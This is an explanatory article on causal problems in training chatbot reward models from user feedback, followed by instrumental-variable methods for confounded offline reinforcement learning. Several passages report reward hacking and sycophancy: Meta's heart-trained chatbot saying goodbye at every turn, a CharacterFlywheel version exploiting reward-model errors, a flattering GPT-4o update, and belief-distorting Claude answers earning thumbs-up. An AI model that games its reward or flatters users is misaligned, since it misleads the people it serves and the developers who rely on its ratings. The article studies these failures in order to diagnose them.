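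The team also tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when raters judge responses one at a time instead of in pairs. They took a public dataset of paired responses, discarded one response from each pair at random, and labelled the other good or bad according to which the rater had preferred. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate. However, a rater's general mood could not affect these labels, because each came from comparing two answers to the same prompt, but it can affect a real user's thumbs-up. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy is lost without pairs when this kind of confounding is absent.

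### Training for hearts and thumbs

Meta then trained two versions of the chatbot to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe, and compared them with a version trained without the heart reward. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
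| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Meta assigned users to the versions at random, so confounding cannot explain the extra hearts. The reward model's average scores had risen by 18% and 33%, so it again ranked the versions correctly, though it somewhat overstated the gains. The larger gain is 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from just under 1% to 19%, and it should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many.

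The training had unwanted side effects. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to a user typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often leave one when a pleasant chat is ending. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

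The end of a chat leads to both farewells and hearts, so it confounds the relationship between them. The transcript usually shows that a chat is ending, but the reward model also scored farewells higher when it wasn't. The drop in helpfulness has a different cause. Users mostly give hearts for warmth, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. Choosing the logged responses at random would not have fixed that.

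Another team at Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), studied similar signals in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes fifteen successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions agreed well with the team's main reward model, which came from comparisons by trained annotators. The team still judged them unfit to optimise directly with reinforcement learning, for the reasons below.

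| What users did | What the signal model favoured | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer | Long answers over clarifying questions | Selection into rating |
| Gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good-nights | Flattery | Confounding by the stage of the chat |
| Rated some tasks, such as romantic role-play or image generation, more favourably than others | Signs of a well-rated task | Confounding by task |
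| Reacted to how earlier turns had gone | A good mood before the response | Confounding by mood |

Nie and colleagues use "confounding" only for the last row, but the definition also covers the two rows above it. Training undervalues the clarifying questions because it counts a missing thumbs-up as a zero, though the user may have been happy with the question.

The team gives no sizes for these errors, and the last two may do less damage than they seem to. An error that depends only on the task or on earlier turns adds the same amount to the reward of every possible response to a prompt, so, like the baseline in REINFORCE, it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The damage starts when a response can include the features the reward model detects, for example by steering an ordinary chat towards romance.

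The failure of version 12 also influenced the decision. In its A/B test, engagement depth (how much active users used the product) fell by 2.9%, and engagement breadth (how regularly people used it) rose by only 0.05%. Version 11 had raised them by 18.2% and 4.5%. On user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal testers' conversations, it did so 43.7% of the time.

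The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. Version 12 is weak evidence about bias in user ratings, because such over-optimisation can happen with unconfounded data and the main reward came from annotators. The team now tries to keep these win rates below 65%. It uses the thumbs-up and continuation models only to help select good responses for the chat model to imitate.

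Bad habits that appear after training can also have causes other than the reward. When the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the chat model copying the style of the conversation history.

### Bad answers that users like

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users. The update had done well in an A/B test, and OpenAI says its offline evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

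Confounding cannot explain a good result in a randomised test, so the users in it apparently did like the flattering model, at least at first. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If that diagnosis is right, the rating measured the wrong thing. It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and neither account compares versions with and without the thumbs reward.

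Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude raise the same concern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations for answers that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Examples included confirming a user's story of persecution and scripting a user's romantic messages word for word. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

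That comparison could be confounded, because users who badly want to be told they are right may both prompt such answers and rate them highly. It could also suffer from selection bias, because nobody knows how the users who left no rating felt. Sharma and colleagues avoided both problems in another test, where they scored different responses to the same synthetic prompts with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more potential for harm.

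Timing may be part of the problem. Some users sent messages that the chatbot had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appears cannot reflect that regret. Better causal methods would not help, because they would only estimate more accurately what earns a thumbs-up.

### Who leaves a rating

The largest bias estimates concern selection into rating, and they are among the least certain. The jump in estimated quality from 34% to 83%, mentioned earlier, comes from a document that describes the correction method, and nobody has checked the 83% figure against complete ratings.

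*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* also includes a simulation in which the true share of good answers is known. Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco took about 10,000 answers, roughly 62% of which GPT-4 had scored as good, and simulated users rating some of them. When users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, the average rating was off by 2.5 percentage points. The error rose to 18 points when users were up to three times as likely to rate bad answers, 36 points at up to ten times, and 43 points at up to thirty times. Correcting for differences between topics in how often people rate reduced the 36-point error only to 25 points.

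An analyst could not have calculated the true figure from the ratings alone. For each topic, a log gives two numbers, how many people rated and what share of their ratings were positive. But there are three unknowns: the quality of the answers, the rating rate of satisfied users and the rating rate of dissatisfied users. Adding rough assumptions about the rating rates changed the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

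Errors of this size matter most to a company that wants to know how good its system is. If satisfaction alone determines who rates, the bias doesn't change the ranking of answers, as the previous section showed. Meta's clarifying questions are a harder case because the response itself affects whether people rate.

### Feedback inside the conversation

Users also type feedback into the chat, for instance by pointing out a mistake or asking for a label on a chart. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examines public logs from LMSYS, where people came mainly to compare chatbots, and WildChat, where they used GPT models for everyday tasks. The researchers labelled the user turns in 109 conversations by hand and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of the later turns.

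Prompts that led to praise were clearer and more demanding than average in WildChat but worse than average in LMSYS, where many were jailbreak attempts. Praise in LMSYS therefore partly measures something that a developer does not want. Because of selection, a reward model also learns from a different subset of users in each log. However, GPT-4o-mini identified the feedback for these comparisons, and it classified only 55% of the hand-labelled turns correctly as positive, negative or no feedback.

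Training on this feedback gave mixed results. The researchers used KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, and tested the models on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. LMSYS feedback lowered Vicuna-7B's score from 26.0 to 21.3, and WildChat feedback lowered it to 24.3. WildChat feedback raised Mistral-7B's score from −19.0 to 11.7, but LMSYS feedback hardly changed it. Confounding, selection and mislabelled feedback could all contribute to these results, and the experiment cannot separate them.

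*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports clearer gains in a narrower setting. Training on shoppers' behaviour substantially improved an agent's recommendations, and training on their typed feedback made it better at dealing with their concerns. Combining the two worked best when the behavioural training came first.

Poor results from typed feedback may also reflect how researchers judge the outcome. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise answers that users had complained about. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only Gemini 3 Flash's informed revision had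 fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time.

The advantage of seeing the complaint is partly circular, because the complaint also defined what counted as a fix. The automatic verdicts on fixes in real conversations also agreed poorly with a human check (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Better evidence comes from 2,000 answers into which the researchers inserted errors, where kappa was 0.81. Simulated complaints about those errors raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%. When only the informed revision had fixed the error, the judge chose it 55% of the time for Gemini and 81% for Qwen. So a developer who checks a log against an AI judge instead of an experiment may replace one faulty measure with another.

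Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to classify whether each complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified only 47.9% this way. The rest included personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. This hidden intent makes logs hard to interpret because the user judged the recipe by a standard the prompt didn't mention. It confounds the log only if the chatbot already had information about the user's diet that the log leaves out.

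## How does an instrument recover the effect of a response?

An instrument is a variable that changes which response a user receives for reasons unconnected with the user. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning*, illustrate the idea with airline tickets. Peak season raises both prices and sales, which confounds the relationship between them. Fuel costs also change ticket prices, but they affect sales only through those prices. If sales fall when fuel becomes more expensive, the analyst can attribute the fall to the ticket price. In a feedback log, the response corresponds to the price, the rating to sales, and the user's hidden intent to the season.

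### Three conditions and a ratio

At the original support desk, the agent sensed whether each user wanted a quick answer or a detailed one, but the log did not record that impression. Suppose the desk's software now tosses a coin for each question and, on heads, shows the agent a flag suggesting a long answer. The agent can ignore the flag. The log records the flag (Z = 1 if it appeared), the length of the answer (A = 1 if long) and the rating R.

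The flag is a valid instrument if it meets three conditions. Relevance means it changes how often the agent sends a long answer. Independence means it shares no cause with the rating, so users with flagged questions want the same things, on average, as everyone else. Exclusion means it affects the rating only through the length of the answer.

| | Flag off | Flag on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
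| Long answers to users who want a quick answer | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Long answers to users who want depth | 80% | 100% | +20 points |
| Long answers to all users | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Satisfied users | 60% | 62% | +2 points |

The analyst can recover the effect from the last two rows, the only ones they can see. The flag changed the answer for 20% of users and raised satisfaction by 2 points. Because it affects users in no other way, those 20% account for the whole rise, and a long answer must have raised their satisfaction by 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10, which is the true effect. Multiplying it by p(1 − p) gives the correct policy gradient, +0.025 at θ = 0. Comparing long and short answers directly in the same log would still make short ones look better.

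Economists call this calculation the Wald ratio:

(E[R | Z = 1] − E[R | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]).

To see what each condition contributes, let r₀(u) be the average rating of a short answer among users with intent u. Let δ(u) be the amount by which a long answer raises that rating, and κ(u) the amount by which the flag raises these users' chance of getting one. Under exclusion, their average rating is r₀(u) + δ(u) P(A = 1 | u, z), so turning the flag on raises it by δ(u)κ(u). Under independence, each intent is equally common with and without the flag, and averaging over all users gives

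E[R | Z = 1] − E[R | Z = 0] = E[δ(U)κ(U)],
E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0] = E[κ(U)].

Relevance ensures that the second quantity, the denominator, isn't zero. If δ is 0.10 for everyone, the ratio is 0.10.

The log shows whether the flag is relevant, and assigning it by coin toss secures independence. Exclusion is harder to establish, and Wu and colleagues call it untestable. Suppose that reading the flag slows agents down, and that the delay alone lowers satisfaction by 3 points. Satisfaction then falls by 1 point when the flag is on, and the ratio is −0.05 instead of +0.10. The small denominator multiplies any such side effect by five, and a larger log doesn't reduce the resulting error.

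The denominator also magnifies sampling error. For n records, the ratio's standard error is about 5/√n, compared with about 1/√n in an experiment where the coin chose the answer's length directly. The desk would need about 26 times as many records to match that experiment's precision. With 2,500 records, the standard error is as large as the effect.

### Users who benefit differently

The derivation also shows that when a long answer helps some users more than others, the ratio is a weighted average of the effects δ(u), with more weight on the users whose chance of a long answer the flag changes most. This equals the plain average if every user benefits equally, or if the flag changes every user's chance of a long answer equally. Both are true in the example. More generally, the two averages are equal when δ and κ are uncorrelated.

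When they are correlated, the ratio can have the wrong sign for a developer who wants to change everyone's answers. Suppose long answers raise satisfaction by 0.10 among users who want depth and lower it by 0.20 among the rest, for an average effect of −0.05. Agents mostly follow the flag when they sense that the user wants depth, so it raises the share of long answers by 18 points in that group and 2 points in the other. The ratio is then

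(0.10 × 0.18 − 0.20 × 0.02) / (0.18 + 0.02) = +0.07.

A developer who trained on this figure would send everyone long answers and make users less satisfied. But the figure correctly describes the users whose answers the flag changed, nine-tenths of whom want depth. Economists call it a local average treatment effect. This interpretation holds only if the flag never makes an agent less likely to send a long answer. If some agents react against the flag, their users' effects get negative weight, and the ratio can fall outside the range of effects users experience.

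### From a ratio to an equation

Most developers have more than two responses to choose from, and they know something about the context X. Let f(a, x) be the average rating that response a would get in context x if the system gave it to everyone there. Write each rating as R = f(A, X) + ε, where ε covers everything else that affects it, including intent. With a valid instrument, ε averages zero at every value of Z and X, so f solves

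E[R − f(A, X) | Z, X] = 0.

This is a conditional moment equation. Ordinary regression solves a similar equation that conditions on A and X instead, and it fails because the agent's choice of response carries information about ε. Writing ε as a separate term also assumes that, within a context, a user's intent can raise or lower the ratings of all responses only by the same amount.

For the support desk, the equation becomes two ordinary ones, one for each setting of the flag:

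0.5 f(long) + 0.5 f(short) = 0.60,
0.7 f(long) + 0.3 f(short) = 0.62.

The solution is f(long) = 0.65 and f(short) = 0.55, the satisfaction rates the desk would get if it sent everyone a long answer or everyone a short one. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the Wald ratio.

When f is a straight line, analysts usually solve the equation by two-stage least squares. They first predict the response from the instrument and then regress the rating on the prediction. At the desk, the predictions are 0.5 and 0.7, and a line through the two average ratings has a slope of 0.10. If f is curved, the analyst has to predict how often each response occurs rather than just the average response, because the average of f over several responses generally differs from f at the average response.

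### When the equation has only one solution

The conditional expectation operator T turns a function of the response into a function of the instrument by averaging:

(Tf)(z, x) = E[f(A, X) | Z = z, X = x].

The moment equation is then Tf = E[R | Z, X]. T and the right-hand side both come from the log, so the remaining problem is to undo the averaging to recover f. The solution is unique if no function other than zero averages to zero at every value of the instrument and context, a condition econometricians call completeness. *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonparametric Models* (Newey and Powell, 2003) shows that completeness is equivalent to identification of f in this model.

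When there are a few possible responses, T is a table of shares, and we can check completeness by counting equations. Suppose the desk adds medium-length answers but keeps the same kind of flag.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag off | 50% | 20% | 30% | 59% |
| Flag on | 30% | 20% | 50% | 61% |

The log now supplies two equations for three unknowns. Satisfaction rates of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 for short, medium and long answers fit both rows exactly. So do 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60, and so do 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70. Medium answers could be the best or the worst, and no amount of such data would show which.

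A third flag setting that changes the share of medium answers would supply the missing equation. A setting that produced 40% short, 20% medium and 40% long answers would not, because that row is the average of the other two. The instrument therefore needs at least as many effective levels as there are responses, where a level is effective if its row can't be made by combining the others. Even without a third setting, the difference between long and short answers is 0.10 in all three solutions, because this flag moves users only between those two lengths, so a developer choosing between them could use the log even though completeness fails.

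Almost every free-text response is different, so an instrument cannot realistically supply a separate source of variation for each one. The analyst has to assume that ratings depend on a limited number of features of the response and context, and the instrument must then provide at least as many independent sources of variation as there are features. *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2021) states this requirement as a condition on the rank of a matrix that links features of the instrument to features of the state and action.

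When the table is small, analysts can check completeness by testing whether its estimated rows differ by more than sampling error. For continuous variables, Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2013), in *On the Testability of Identification in Some Nonparametric Models with Endogeneity*, proved that no useful test exists under general conditions. Any test that accepts completeness at most 5% of the time when completeness fails also accepts it at most 5% of the time when completeness holds. The difficulty comes from functions that swing rapidly up and down, because they average to almost zero at every value of the instrument. A tiny change in the distribution can make those averages exactly zero, which would make completeness fail, and no fixed sample size is enough to rule out every such change.

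Liao and colleagues consider completeness a relatively weak assumption when it is limited to bounded functions, and they point out that many families of distributions satisfy this version. So completeness may often be reasonable, but the analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of how the log arose. Restricting f to a few features makes the condition checkable, but requires an assumption about which features matter.

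### Learning how the state changes

In a conversation, a response affects later messages as well as the immediate rating. Most work on instruments for sequences uses a confounded Markov decision process, where the log records the state S_t but a hidden variable U_t influences both the action and what follows. This setting is easier than the confounded POMDP, where the state itself is hidden.

Liao and colleagues assume that the analyst already knows the reward for each state and action, and needs to learn only how the state changes. In their model,

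S_{t+1} = F(S_t, A_t) + e_t,

where the noise e_t also influenced the logged action. Their motivating example concerns newborns who may need intensive care. Unrecorded information about the mother affects both the choice of hospital and the baby's health, but the extra travel time to a better-equipped hospital affects only the choice. Regressing the next state on the current state and action gives the wrong F, because the action is informative about e_t. An instrument Z_t that is independent of the noise gives

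E[S_{t+1} − F(S_t, A_t) | S_t, Z_t] = 0,

which is the earlier equation with the next state in place of the rating. Conditioning on S_t matters here. In this model, the instrument is independent of the current state, so by itself it can't reveal how the next state depends on the current one.

Choosing F to minimise squared prediction error would only reproduce the confounded regression. Liao and colleagues instead solve, for each component of the state,

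min over F, max over u: E[(F(S, A) − S′) u(Z)] − ½ E[u(Z)²],

where S′ is the next state. For any candidate F, the maximising u is the average prediction error at each value of the instrument. The minimisation then drives those averages towards zero, while individual errors can stay large. With F in hand, their algorithm works backwards from the last step, calculates the value of each action from the estimated transitions, and picks the best.

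This result depends on the noise being additive. In a conversation, that would mean hidden frustration makes the next message angrier by the same amount whatever the reply. This is false if an apology calms only the users who were already upset. Liao and colleagues point out that when noise can interact with the action, different functions F can produce the same data even if the instrument is valid. *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022) relies on a similar condition, that the confounder averages zero at each value of a discrete instrument.

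The basic model also draws fresh noise at every step, whereas a user's intent often lasts for the whole conversation. If a lasting factor adds the same e to every next state, subtracting consecutive states cancels it. If the factor alters the transitions in other ways, the method still works provided the factor alters them in the same way after deployment. The 2021 paper supports these claims with proofs but no experiments. Its bound on the data required rises sixteenfold when its measure of the instrument's strength halves.

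### Reweighting the log with the flag

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022) assume, instead of additive noise, that the instrument changes the chance of each action by an amount that may depend on the recorded state but not on the hidden variable. In the notation above, κ is the same for every intent, while δ can vary.

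Their method replaces the usual weight, π(a | s) divided by the behaviour policy's probability, with one built from the instrument. With two actions and two flag settings, the weight is

ρ = ± π(a | s) / (Δ(s, a) Θ(s, z)).

Here Δ is the change in the action's probability when the flag favours it, and Θ is the probability of the flag setting. The sign is positive if the agent did what the flag favoured and negative otherwise. At the support desk, Δ is 0.2 and Θ is 0.5. To find the value of always sending long answers, the analyst gives long answers a weight of +10 when the flag was on and −10 when it was off, and ignores short ones. Users who received a long answer and were satisfied make up 38% of the flagged cases and 25% of the others, so the estimate is

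10 × 0.5 × 0.38 − 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.65.

The same calculation for short answers gives 0.55. The subtraction works because the flag raises the share of long answers by the same amount in each intent group, so the extra long answers go to a representative mix of users. The agent's original choices, which depended on intent, cancel out.

For sequences, Fu and colleagues use the weight in two ways. One is a recursion for the value of being in state s,

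V(s) = E[ρ_t (R_t + γV(S_{t+1})) | S_t = s],

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The other skips the value function and averages ρ_t w(S_t) R_t over the log, where w(s) is how often the target policy would visit state s relative to how often the log does. Both require the hidden variable to be memoryless, which means that once the current state is known, earlier events are no guide to it. A user who wants depth on every turn violates this unless the recorded state reveals the preference.

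The analyst can avoid the memoryless assumption by following each conversation to its end and multiplying the weights across turns, but the product grows quickly. With a weight of ±10 per turn, a conversation with five long answers would have a weight of ±100,000 in the estimate for a policy that always sends long answers.

Fu and colleagues compute a cautious estimate of each candidate policy's value and choose the policy with the highest estimate. The recursion requires the log to cover only the states that the best policy would visit, whereas the weighting method requires it to cover those that any candidate would visit. They report promising results in a simulation modelled on the records of kidney-transplant patients.

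### Mixing the flag settings

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead let κ vary and require δ to be constant. The flag can influence some users more than others, but the action must have the same average effect on the reward and the next state whatever the hidden variable is.

Their formula mixes the flag settings until the share of each action matches the target policy's. A policy that sends long answers 60% of the time matches an equal mix of flag on (70%) and flag off (50%), so its value is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.61. A policy that always sends long answers is outside that range and needs weights of 2.5 and −1.5, so its value is 2.5 × 0.62 − 1.5 × 0.60 = 0.65. Even the equal mix relies on a constant effect, because the agent sends most long answers to users who want depth, while the policy ignores intent. Over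 several steps, Xu and colleagues apply the Wald ratio within each state to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

The basic method also needs a memoryless hidden variable. A proposed extension handles hidden states that persist by using earlier and later observations as proxies.

In simulations with up to 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps, they compared their estimator with three that ignore confounding and treat the instrument as an ordinary part of the state. Theirs had the smallest error throughout, and its error generally fell as the data grew, while the errors of the other three hardly changed. The simulated rewards and transitions were additive, so the key assumption held by design. In a smaller simulation, the assumption failed slightly. In one state, the action raised the chance of a reward by 15 percentage points for one value of the hidden variable and 23 for the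 other. The Wald ratio for that reward would be 0.193, close to the true average of 0.190, so this simulation did not test serious violations.

Xu and colleagues also studied a company that advertises its apps. The company decided at random whether to bid for each advertising slot, which makes the bid a natural instrument for whether a consumer saw the ad. Rival bids are the hidden variable, since they affect both whether the ad appears and what the consumer sees instead. For privacy reasons, the team fitted a simulator to the company's data and tested the estimators on simulated data. Their estimator was almost unbiased, while the others substantially underestimated the policy's value. But the team calculated the "true" value in the simulator with its own identification formula. The test therefore shows that the estimator computes the formula accurately, but not whether the ad's effect on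 real consumers is the same whatever rivals bid.

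## Which variables in a feedback log could serve as instruments?

The support desk built its flag to be an instrument. A company with an existing log has to look for something that already shifted the responses at random, and its past experiments are the obvious place to start. Netflix runs thousands of A/B tests a year, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025).

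A randomized experiment often makes an instrument unnecessary. If a company assigns model versions at random and wants to know which one users rate higher, it can compare the average ratings. It may also want to know which responses led to those ratings, so that it can train a new model. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that ordinary regression of ratings on context and text within the experiment gives the right reward if the randomly assigned model writes a single answer from the logged context alone.

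Instruments become useful when the company randomised something but intent still influenced the text. This happens when users can switch away from the model they were assigned, when a human agent edits the draft, or when the model draws on memory that the log omits. The same problem arises when the analyst studies a property of a whole conversation, such as its length, because the user's replies help determine it.

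### Testing the candidates

| Candidate | Does it change the response? | Is it unrelated to the user? | Does it affect the rating only through the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of model versions | Yes, usually in many ways | Yes | Not if speed, layout or the mix of raters also changes |
| Random default model that users can change | Yes, for users who keep it | Yes | Not if having to switch annoys people |
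| Router that sends some queries to a random model | Yes | Yes, for those queries | Not if the models differ in speed or users see their names |
| Random system prompt | Yes, in a direction the developer chooses | Yes | Mostly, because users see only the answer |
| Staggered release dates | Yes | Rarely, unless the company drew the dates by lot | Not if the launch brings publicity or a new interface |
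| Random assignment of raters | No | Yes | No, because some raters are more lenient |

Random assignment of model versions easily passes the first two tests but tends to fail the third. A new version may answer more slowly or arrive with a new screen layout, and users may react to either. It may also change who leaves a rating. Suppose a new version raises the share of long answers from 50% to 70% and true satisfaction from 60% to 62%, as the support desk's flag did. Under the old version, 10% of users left a rating, whatever they thought of the answer. The new version has a more prominent thumbs-down button, so 12% of dissatisfied users now rate, while satisfied users still rate at 10%. The share of positive ratings therefore falls from 60% to 57.6%. Dividing this 2.4-point fall by the 20-point rise in long answers gives an effect of −0.12, when the true effect is +0.10.

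A company can prevent some of these failures by slowing the faster version down or launching the new layout separately, but not after the experiment has ended. An outcome recorded for every user, such as whether they return the next week, avoids the selection problem, but it measures something other than satisfaction with the answer.

When users choose their own model, like the reader who prefers concise prose, the company could randomize which model the menu preselects and use that default as an instrument for the model each reader ends up with. The estimate would describe the readers who keep whichever model is preselected, and they probably care less about style than the readers who switch.

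Ordinary routing does not qualify as an instrument because, as Frauen and colleagues point out, a router may send harder queries to larger models. A company would have to send some queries to a randomly chosen model and record which ones. Server load also has problems as an instrument, even if queries go to a smaller model whenever the larger one is busy, because busy hours bring different users and a busy system may reply more slowly.

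Randomly assigned system prompts are the most promising candidate. The user never sees the instruction, the model stays the same, and the developer can target a particular feature of the response. But an instruction to be brief may also make answers blunter or less careful. In that case, the prompt is a valid instrument for the whole text but not for length alone.

Release dates are less reliable instruments because companies rarely choose them at random. For example, paying customers, who differ from other users, may get a new model first. An analyst can account for fixed differences between the groups by comparing changes in satisfaction instead of levels. Suppose satisfaction rises from 60% to 64% among the early group, whose share of long answers goes up by 20 points, and from 55% to 56% among a group still waiting. The extra rise of 3 points gives an estimated effect of long answers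 on satisfaction of 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15. This is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release, and if the launch didn't affect ratings in other ways, as news coverage or a new interface easily could.

Assigning raters at random stops them from choosing what they rate, but it doesn't provide an instrument, because the response is written before the rater sees it. Courts offer a better design. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) mentions studies that use the random assignment of federal judges as an instrument, which can work because the judge decides the case. At a support desk, the agent who writes the answer is in the judge's position. If the software assigns questions to agents at random and some agents habitually write more than others, then which agent gets the question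 affects the length of the answer. The analyst would still have to argue that agents who write more do not also know more.

### How many features can an experiment separate?

Suppose a developer tests two system prompts against the usual one. The table shows the average answer under each. The numbers are invented.

| System prompt | Words | Caveats | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 300 | 2 | 60% |
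| "Be brief" | 200 | 1 | 61% |
| "Leave out caveats" | 300 | 0 | 68% |

In the third arm, removing two caveats raised satisfaction by 8 points, or 4 points each. The brief answers had one caveat fewer, which accounts for a gain of 4 points, but their satisfaction rose by only 1 point, so cutting 100 words must have lowered it by 3. A developer who ran only the first two arms and treated the prompt as an instrument for length would wrongly conclude that cutting 100 words raises satisfaction by 1 point, because the prompt changed both length and the number of caveats.

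The calculation assumes that nothing else about the answers matters. If the prompts also changed how warm the answers were, the developer would need a fourth arm. In general, suppose the reward is linear in d features of the response, and let m_i(j) be the average of feature i in arm j. Then

E[R | Z = j] = α + β₁m₁(j) + … + β_d m_d(j).

An experiment with k arms gives k of these equations. One is needed to determine the constant α, leaving k − 1 contrasts between arms to determine the d coefficients. So the experiment can identify the effects of at most k − 1 features, and fewer if some arms change the features in the same proportions as others.

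Recorded context, such as the topic of a question, can relax this limit. Suppose "Be brief" shortens coding answers without changing their caveats but removes caveats from medical answers. Comparing answers with and without the instruction then gives a different contrast for each topic. The developer can combine these contrasts by assuming that a caveat has the same effect on a programmer's satisfaction as on a patient's. If the effects differ by topic, the developer needs the extra contrasts to estimate the additional coefficients.

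No finite number of arms can identify an unrestricted function of the text, because infinitely many such functions fit the same finite set of averages. Van der Laan and colleagues make the usual assumption that hidden intent adds to the rating separately from the response. They show that the value of a target policy is then identified only if its distribution of responses is a weighted combination of the arms' distributions. Negative weights are allowed, as in the method of mixing flag settings described earlier. But a new language model's distribution will hardly ever be exactly such a combination of older models' distributions.

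The policy gradient has the same limit. A small change to one parameter makes some responses more likely and others less likely. The arm averages determine how that change affects expected reward only if the pattern of increases and decreases is a combination of differences between arms. k arms give at most k − 1 independent patterns, while a large language model has billions of parameters.

### Pooling many experiments

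Combining experiments can provide more contrasts. Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, consider a video service that wants to know how watching funny, serious, short or long videos affects its users. No single A/B test can answer this, because it is hard to change how many funny videos people watch without also changing how many of the other types they watch. They call tests that change several of these at once "fat hand" interventions. They use the test group each user belonged to, across many experiments, as the instrument.

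When the groups are of equal size, two-stage least squares amounts to averaging each feature and the outcome within each group, then regressing the outcome averages on the feature averages. Companies usually have these averages already, and the method can be run without individual records.

Most A/B tests have small effects, and adding more tests does not remove the resulting bias. Random assignment balances hidden intent between groups only approximately. By chance, one group will contain slightly more users who want depth, which changes both its average feature value and its average outcome. If the tests barely change the feature, these chance differences account for most of the variation between groups, and the regression reproduces the confounding it was meant to remove.

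For a single feature, as the number of groups grows without limit, Peysakhovich and Eckles find that the estimate settles at

β + γψ(σ_U²/n) / (ψ²σ_U²/n + σ_ε²/n + σ_Z²).

Here β is the true effect, n is the number of users per group, and ψ and γ measure how strongly intent affects the feature and the outcome. σ_U², σ_ε² and σ_Z² are the variances of intent, of other noise in the feature, and of the tests' true effects on the feature. Suppose σ_Z² is 0.001 and every other quantity except n equals 1. Ordinary regression on individual users then has a bias of 0.5. Pooled experiments with 1,000 users per group have a bias of 0.33, however many experiments there are. With 100,000 users per group, the bias falls to 0.01.

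Peysakhovich and Eckles reduce the bias by discarding groups whose average features differ from normal by no more than chance could explain, which leaves mainly the strong tests. In the example with 1,000 users, keeping only tests drawn from a population with σ_Z² = 0.01 would lower the bias from 0.33 to 0.08. A stricter threshold leaves fewer groups and makes the estimate noisier.

Choosing the threshold requires a special kind of cross-validation. The analyst splits every group in half, fits the model on the first halves, and uses each first half's features to predict the average outcome in the second half. The two halves received the same treatment but contain different people, so a model that relies on confounding from a chance surplus of one kind of user in the first half predicts the second half badly.

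They tested this on 798 groups from A/B tests at Facebook, with seven performance indicators as the features. The indicators and the tests' effects on them came from real data, but the researchers invented the indicators' effects on the outcome so they would know the right answer. Standard two-stage least squares cut the squared error by more than 70% compared with ordinary regression. Discarding weak groups cut it further, almost to the level of a method that knew each test's true effect on the indicators.

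This evidence supports the estimator but not the exclusion assumption, because the simulation was built to satisfy that assumption. In a real archive, each test may affect users in ways that the seven indicators miss. Discarding groups also helped less in simulations where each test had independent effects on the features. A group could then pass the threshold because of a large effect on one feature, even though its averages for the other features were mostly noise.

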